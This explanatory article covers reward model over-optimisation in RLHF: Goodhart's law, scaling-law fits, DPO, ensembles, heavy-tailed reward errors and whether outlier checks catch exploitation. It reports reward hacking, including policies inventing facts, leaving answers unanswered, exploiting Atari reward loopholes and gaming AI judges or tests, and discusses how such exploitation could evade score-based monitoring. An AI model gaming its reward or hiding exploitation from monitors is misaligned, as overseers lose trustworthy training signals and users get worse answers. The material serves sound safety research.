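# Over-optimised reward models and whether outlier statistics can detect their exploitation

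## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to over-optimise it?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system, ideally as people would. Developers of language models use one because training requires far more judgments than people can supply. They collect a limited number of human comparisons between outputs, fit the reward model to those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

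A reward model's scores only approximate human judgement, and hard training against them tends to push a model towards responses for which the approximation is bad. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Reinforcement learning then made apologetic responses more and more likely, until the run collapsed. The paper lists other surface features that can inflate a score, including length, markdown formatting, certain word sequences and emojis.

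### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a reward model to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They paid labellers to choose the better of two summaries of a post, and collected about 65,000 of these comparisons. To make the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number.

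That leaves the question of how to get numbers out of comparisons, since no labeller ever wrote down a score. The standard answer is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

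If two summaries have equal scores, the network gives each a 50% chance of being the labeller's choice. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeller's choice. This penalty is 0.13 if the chosen summary led by 2 and 2.13 if it trailed by 2, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

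The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparisons can determine only relative rewards. Because labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and an answer that scores 6 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 4 on another.

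The unit is slightly better defined, because a difference of 1 between two scores always stands for the same odds, about 2.7 to 1, that the higher-scoring output is preferred. But the size of the differences depends on how consistently the labellers chose as well as on how much better one output is. In experiments at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used artificial labels that always favoured the better output, even when it was only slightly better. The resulting scores misstated the real odds, so the researchers had to rescale them. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) treated the scale as arbitrary and reset it every 100,000 steps of training.

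Each team chooses where to put zero on its reward scale. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, while Gao and colleagues set zero at the average score of the untrained policy (the policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability). A reader can therefore interpret a raw score of 6 only by comparing it with other scores.

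These networks score ordinary outputs fairly well. On news summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But its errors had a pattern. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only about 65% of the time, whereas a second group of people preferred it about 76% of the time. A smaller reward model had a quirk much like the one about apologies. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. This raised the score about two times in three.

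A quirk like that does little harm if the network only grades summaries, but it matters once those grades are used to train a second system.

### Two ways to push the score up

The first way is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. For their chat models, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and credited each with its score minus the average score of the other seven. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy, so a feature that raises scores early becomes more common and receives more reward in the next round.

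Best-of-n is much simpler. It draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which outputs reach the user without changing the policy. Suppose a policy apologises in 10% of its responses and the reward model ranks every apology above everything else. The best of eight draws will then be an apology 57% of the time.

To say how far either method has moved things, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take each possible output, compute the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the initial policy apologises 10% of the time and the trained one 50% of the time, and if only that distinction counts, the divergence is

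0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats

A policy that always apologises would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the starting policy, and an unchanged policy would be at 0. There are far more than two possible whole responses, so real distances can be much larger.

If no two outputs tie, the KL divergence for best-of-n is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.2 nats for n = 8, 5.2 nats for n = 512, and only about 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same effect, so the measure is useful for comparing runs of the same method but misleading for comparing the two methods.

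KL divergence is also used as a penalty during training. Most RLHF set-ups subtract from the reward a coefficient β times the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the current policy and its probability under the initial policy. An output that the initial policy would almost never have produced then needs a very high score to offset the penalty. In three of the summarisation runs of Stiennon and colleagues, all against the same reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 increased the KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then to 19 nats. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near outputs like those the reward model saw in training, where its scores should be most reliable. It does not correct errors the reward model makes on those outputs.

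### Proxy reward, true reward and Goodhart's law

The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, and the *true reward* is what the designer wants. Nobody can compute the true reward directly, so experiments use a stand-in, sometimes a panel of people. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model, whose output they called the gold reward. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between true and proxy reward the proxy gap.

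*Over-optimisation* means training or selecting against the proxy past the point where the true reward stops rising. *Exploitation*, often called reward hacking in the literature, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without a matching gain in the true reward. Over-optimisation describes a policy's average behaviour, whereas exploitation can occur in only a few responses. For example, a policy might insert a pointless apology into one answer in fifty while the other forty-nine improve, and its average true reward would still be rising. Detecting exploitation early means finding it at this stage.

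Economists had a name for the general problem long before. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later split the law into four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also sets out:

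- **Regressional:** the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest proxy scores partly chooses lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range and comes loose from it at the extremes.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so pushing up the first can leave the second where it was.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with aims of its own games the proxy.

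Gao and colleagues worked through what each kind would look like in a reward model. For the regressional kind, they assumed that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true reward then rises with the proxy, but by less, depending on how much of the variance is noise. If noise makes up half the variance, an output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward 2 points above average. A higher proxy reward therefore always means a higher expected true reward. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so regressional error under these assumptions could not be the whole explanation.

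They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparison data. The reward model learns that longer is better at any length, and training pushes the policy to write answers so long that this is no longer true. The causal kind can also involve length, because informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer does not make it informative.

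Gao and colleagues did not expect to see the adversarial kind in 2022, because their models were too weak for it. That expectation is now out of date, since two of the four classes in Wang and colleagues' taxonomy cover exploitation aimed at the evaluation itself, such as manipulating an AI judge or rewriting the tests that grade a piece of code.

### Two early observations

Ibarz and colleagues, at DeepMind and OpenAI, trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the game score. The agents' reward came from a reward model trained on comparisons between clips under two seconds long. In most runs, a program compared the clips and favoured the one that had earned more points. The researchers could therefore treat the game score as the true reward and check it at any time.

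In the normal set-up, fresh comparisons kept arriving while the agent trained. To test the reward models, the researchers froze the finished one from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was already fully trained, and it did much worse in three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model.

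This kind of persistent exploitation appeared only when the reward model was frozen. With fresh feedback, clips of the exploiting behaviour were soon sent for comparison and lost, and the reward model changed accordingly. This is encouraging, but it requires someone (or, here, a program that knew the game score) to keep judging what the agent does.

Stiennon and colleagues found the same thing in language. They trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying the KL penalty from strong to weak, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people's preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. Samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point were long, poor and full of oddities, though they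 still conveyed the rough gist of the post. The final policies had moved only 14 to 18 nats. Optimising for ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a reference text, by selecting the highest-scoring summaries also made them worse past a certain point, which came sooner and at a lower peak quality than with the reward model.

### What a developer can see

Both teams could tell that something had gone wrong because they could compare the reward model's score with a second, trusted measure. The Atari team had the game's own score, and Stiennon and colleagues paid people to judge the summaries. Their comparison data alone took thousands of hours of labelling. Gao and colleagues needed measurements at many points along many runs and thought human labels would be too expensive, so they used the gold reward model instead.

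In an ordinary training run, the true reward is unknown except for outputs that someone spot-checks. The proxy score is available for every output at every step because training already computes it. Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, for example, each covered about a million outputs. But the average proxy score rises both when the policy improves and when it learns to exploit the reward model, so developers cannot tell which is happening from the curve they watch most closely. People therefore look for other warning signs in the scores, such as single responses that score far above the rest.

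## How far does a policy drift from the intended objective?

During over-optimisation, the true reward typically climbs and levels off, and in many experiments it then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022, and most later studies have copied their use of a gold reward model.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of responses to the same instruction, and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This gave them 100,000 artificial comparisons, of which they set aside a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. Neither method used the gold score,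 which the researchers recorded separately in standard deviations.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy with 12 million parameters gave its top score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it chose a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold reward model rated slightly above the sponge. Gold scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve that rose, peaked and fell.

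### Two formulas for the drift

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In their reinforcement learning runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For best-of-n, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n.

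Two formulas fitted the gold curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and α and β are fitted to the data. (This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which has the same name.) A larger α makes the gains faster, and a larger β makes them end sooner.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd and the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd ln d, so the slope is α − β ln d − β. This is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

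| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

In a made-up example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The gold reward there is 1.25 standard deviations above its starting value, and it falls to 1.16 at the best of 60,000. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would move to 25 nats. Reaching it would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, so nobody could over-optimise that reward model by best-of-n in practice.

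Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 when the policy has moved 20 nats. It falls to 0.67 at 64 nats, and by about 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different ones, so the fit alone is modest evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy.

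They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, the one curve that a developer can normally see.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more resistant to over-optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size, and only β fell as the reward models grew. Small changes in β move the peak a lot because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal errors, which suggests that larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar outputs.

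More comparisons also helped, although the coefficients varied less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much drift a given amount of data can support. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can be used to identify a good response only among those. The best of 2M draws is, on average, no more than σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean, which limits the possible gain. Limiting the KL divergence to K nats also limits the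 gain, to σ√(2K). Once K exceeds ln 2M, the data limit is the lower of the two and moving the policy further only adds risk, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

One experiment tested the data ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A straight line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the results don't settle the exact formula. Under either logarithmic formula, peak gold reward rises slowly as data is added. The experiment used best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

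In 2022, Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered surprisingly little. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers had thought a larger policy might find the reward model's errors sooner. They suggest that reinforcement learning may work like updating a prior belief, with the initial policy as the prior. A larger policy would then start from a better prior without putting more pressure on the reward model. Two sizes are limited evidence, though, and the researchers warned that their formulas could fail for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

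Runs with different KL penalties had the same gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping: a penalised run stopped drifting sooner, and its gold reward levelled off at the value an unpenalised run had at the same divergence. The penalty also widened the gap between the two rewards, because it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a developer still has to know roughly where the gold reward peaks in order to choose the penalty, and finding that peak requires some measure of the true reward.

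All these results concern the gap between the proxy and the gold reward model. The experiment does not measure a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. Labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked, and a proxy that matched their choices perfectly would reproduce that mistake.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the initial policy. The trained policy implies a reward proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one.

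Policies trained without a separate reward model also over-optimised. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. For all three methods, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved further from its starting point. With loose constraints, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data.

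Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall is therefore much better established than the exact curve. The effect also appears in reinforcement learning with rubrics, which are written checklists for grading responses. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

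Model size mattered much more with the direct methods. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant, especially under IPO. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so this result fits the earlier finding that large reward models are harder to over-optimise.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference comparisons that constrain the policy too little. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. DPO's training objective is satisfied as long as A and B are equally likely, so a policy that gives each 50% satisfies it, but so does one that always answers C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so probability can drift towards the many responses that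 no labeller has judged.

The usual training statistics were little help in detecting over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting labellers' preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries.

### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model has an exploitable error, another may not share it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. It combined their scores for each response in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

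Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give a second response 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, even though only one model rates it highly. The second has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2. The second also scores higher if we subtract 0.5 times the variance from the mean, because the first response's variance of 4 reduces its score to 1. Taking the minimum protects against over-optimisation only if at least one of the five models does not overrate the response.

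Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, they saw no over-optimisation when they took the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalised their variance. Averaging the rewards still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

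Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality. The KL penalty therefore looks more useful alongside an ensemble than it did on its own.

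With noisy labels, the variance between the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that policies trained on the mean were moving towards responses that some of the models overrated.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Another remedy is to stop optimising, collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed, without testing, that k rounds split a total distance d equally and that the coefficients stay the same. The final gold reward would then be βd ln k higher than with one round, so adding a second round helps more than adding a fourth.

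In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. After the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. When the policy restarted from its initial version in each round, the fourth-round policies' gold reward stayed above zero even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

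The best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, although this meant each round took more compute than the last. With the smallest reward models, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. Restarting the policy from its initial version each round was also important. When training continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already over-optimised usually stayed bad, even with a better reward model.

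Wolf and colleagues also changed how they measured the gap between proxy and gold. Most studies compare the two average scores, but averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses, which have a large influence on training. Suppose one reward model scores 100 responses at 0 each, while another scores 99 of them at −0.1 and the last at 9.9. Both averages are 0, but training on the second model would push the policy strongly towards that last response.

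They therefore compared whole distributions of scores using the *maximum mean discrepancy*. This measure starts from a similarity function k, which is large for two scores that are close together and small for two that are far apart. If x and x′ are proxy scores and y and y′ are gold scores, all drawn at random, the squared discrepancy is

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

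If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The more the distributions differ, the smaller the last average is compared with the first two. Because reward models use different scales, Wolf and colleagues standardised the scores first. They compared the scores every 300 training steps, on 2,000 instructions held out of training.

In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved far from its start, and it rose fastest in the first round. The average scores alone did not show all of this. However, the measure is a research tool, because it requires gold scores for the same responses, and a developer who had those could check the true reward directly.

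### How exploitable are current reward models?

Reward models have improved since 2022, but they still have large blind spots. Liu, Bo and colleagues introduced RewardHackBench in *HARVE* (2026). It contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one designed to appeal to a reward model. Of these pairs, 784 cover law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers for these, and GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping its length and structure. The other 419 pairs come from an existing general-purpose test.

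On 967 of these pairs, eight open reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the good answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results were much worse on some flaws. One 3-billion-parameter model was right every time on one type of broken reasoning but only 21.4% of the time when the flawed answer lacked appropriate caveats. Training against that model could easily teach a policy to sound more certain than it should.

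Size alone did not fix this, as the 20-billion-parameter model scored below two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues had more success editing the final layer of each reward model to make it less sensitive to particular flaws, which raised the share of correct choices on those flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The method needs examples of a flaw in advance, and they did not train any policies against the edited models. Their benchmark therefore shows which errors a policy could exploit, but not how often a policy would learn to exploit them during training.

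Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies using small open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They put proxy and gold rewards on the same scale and calculated the share of the proxy's rise that was not matched by a rise in gold reward. If the proxy rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, for example, the unmatched share is 40%. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, this share was 41% to 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% to 66% for the Llama policies. The choice of policy made more difference here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and Wang, Du and colleagues suggest that the weaker Llama policy had less room for real improvement.

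More preference data again reduced the problem. In best-of-64, the unmatched share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. An ensemble did not help when Wang and colleagues rewarded the policy with the lower of two scores from reward models of different families. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on a single reward model. Coste and colleagues used a larger ensemble of five models, so the two results do not directly conflict, but they show that taking the minimum score does not always help.

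The gold reward in these runs mostly levelled off instead of collapsing. In the first Qwen run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues credit their KL penalty, which would fit the idea that a penalty works like early stopping. Most of the 2022 runs had no such penalty. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes conditions under which the true reward instead rises throughout, falls from the start, or dips and then recovers.

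A policy's behaviour can change greatly even when the gold curve is flat. When Wang and colleagues asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 83% to 95% before training. The Llama reward model's weakness was that it favoured displays of diligence. Policies trained against it invented much less, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% to 21% before training, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

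## Do exploited responses get unusual scores?

An outlier rule flags responses that score far above the rest, so it can catch exploitation only if exploited responses have such scores. Whether they do depends on the reward model's errors, since a few enormous errors are easy to see in the scores but many modest ones are not.

A common version of the rule puts the cut-off, or fence, at the third quartile plus three times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores). If scores follow a normal curve, this fence is 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one response in 850,000 scores above it.

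### When every score contains some error

For regressional Goodhart, where each score is the sum of a normally distributed true value and an independent normal error, Gao and colleagues give this formula:

expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

The last fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If true quality and error both have a variance of 1, half of any gain in the score, large or small, is error.

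No single score looks unusual. Suppose a response of average quality gets an error of +2, which is larger than about 98% of errors. Its score is then 2 points above average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41), so this response is only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. About 8% of all responses score higher, and the fence is 6.7 points above average.

### Rare but enormous errors

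However, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may give no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed when the probability of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

For example, suppose the initial policy gives a certain output once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1,000 when ordinary responses score about 0. A new policy gives this output 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its mean reward is higher by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is

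0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

That is tiny. The final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues had moved 14 to 18 nats.

Rarer outputs with higher scores may raise the mean reward as much with less KL divergence. If another output scores 10,000 and has a base probability of one in ten million, producing it 0.1% of the time also raises the mean by 10, but adds only 0.008 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward has a heavy tail, then for any target mean reward and any KL limit above zero, there is a policy that reaches the target within the limit.

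This isn't possible with an exponential tail. If the probability of scoring above x is e^−x, reaching 1,000 in 1% of responses requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and so does reaching 10,000 in 0.1% of responses.

If the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, it hardly changes under these policies, because they almost always behave like the initial policy. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this result, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true reward ends up no higher than before training. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the outcome depends on the tail distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

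These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a run with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely end with both high reward and high KL divergence. They are more worried about runs that hold KL divergence to a fixed target.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Exploited responses mostly don't seem to get unusual scores, at least on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, with the longer tail on the low side. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) were also roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings had a heavier tail than a normal curve and included one outlier, which made them harder to interpret.

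Random sampling is a poor way to find extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for them with a method developed to find jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in mean reward, and would need a KL divergence of 13 nats to do so. In the invented example above, a divergence of 0.08 nats was enough for a gain of 10.

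Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition maths problem. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) had to construct heavy-tailed rewards for its experiments because common open reward models looked light-tailed on familiar prompts.

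*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) is a partial exception. It scored every possible one-token response to a prompt and found that, for every reward model tested, the scores had a long right tail, with a few tokens scoring far above the rest. A long tail is not necessarily heavy in the strict sense, and one-token responses are unusual, but the search did find a skew that samples of ordinary text had not shown.

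The samples are also too small to rule out the kind of error in the example. If an output has a base probability of one in a million, 16,000 draws have a 1.6% chance of including it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Whether or Where?* that however well best-of-n selection works up to some n, a rare defect could still wipe out the gains at a larger n.

Heavy tails also seem more likely in some settings. Kwa's May 2024 forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, lists several: agents that exploit bugs in physics simulators often reach values thousands of times larger than normal, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a policy might persuade a judge to give an enormous score if the scale has no upper limit.

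### Would anyone notice?

The post originally said that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the initial one by watching what it does. A commenter disagreed, arguing that to learn the behaviour, the policy would have to produce some of the extremely high-scoring outputs during training, where developers could see them. People might miss these outputs if they only read a small sample. But if the scores were high enough to change the policy even though the outputs were so rare, it should be "trivial to catch them as outliers". The commenter allowed one exception, a model that works out how its reward is calculated and goes straight to the high-scoring behaviour without practising it, but considered this much more speculative.

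Kwa called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult". Kwa still worried that future training methods might optimise better and be more opaque, so that people could not simply look for outliers in the reward distribution. For instance, an agent might learn from situations it simulates internally. Kwa had no particular sense, however, that the field was heading that way.

The commenter is right about rare exploitation that has a large effect on the mean. If 1% of responses are exploitative and none scores more than 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, they can add at most 0.047 standard deviations to the average score. A rare behaviour that adds much more than this must include scores above the fence. Someone who read 20 responses from the policy in the example would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing strange, whereas a program that checked every score would flag the first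 1,000 immediately. The program might also flag the behaviour before it spread, because a run of a million responses, about the size of Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs, would have a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-million output even if training never made it more common.

But the argument only covers rare exploitation. If half of all responses are exploitative, each needs to gain only 2 standard deviations to raise the average by 1. The argument also concerns only effects on the proxy reward, and a response with an ordinary score can still do serious harm. Kwa's reply describes a way the check could fail, without evidence that any current system works like that. It does establish that the check depends on access to the scores that drive learning.

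### Best-of-n and the fence

Best-of-n sampling is a useful test because it always picks the highest-scoring of n responses. If scores are normally distributed, the average winning score is the mean plus σ × E(n), where σ is the standard deviation and E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The fence for outliers is 4.7σ above the mean.

| n | Average winner, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the winner crosses the fence |
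|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.001% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 4.3 | 7% |

The largest n that Gao and colleagues tried was 60,000. Aouad and colleagues stopped at 8,192, where the average winner would score 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. So best-of-n can over-optimise a reward model substantially while almost every winner stays inside the fence. A winner outside the fence would not necessarily be a bad response, since a perfect reward model with normally distributed scores would also produce such winners.

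Heavy-tailed scores are much more likely than normal scores to lie beyond the fence. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, about 0.6% of ordinary draws lie beyond its fence, and the best of 512 draws lies beyond it 96% of the time. For normal scores, the best of 512 draws lies beyond the fence 0.06% of the time.

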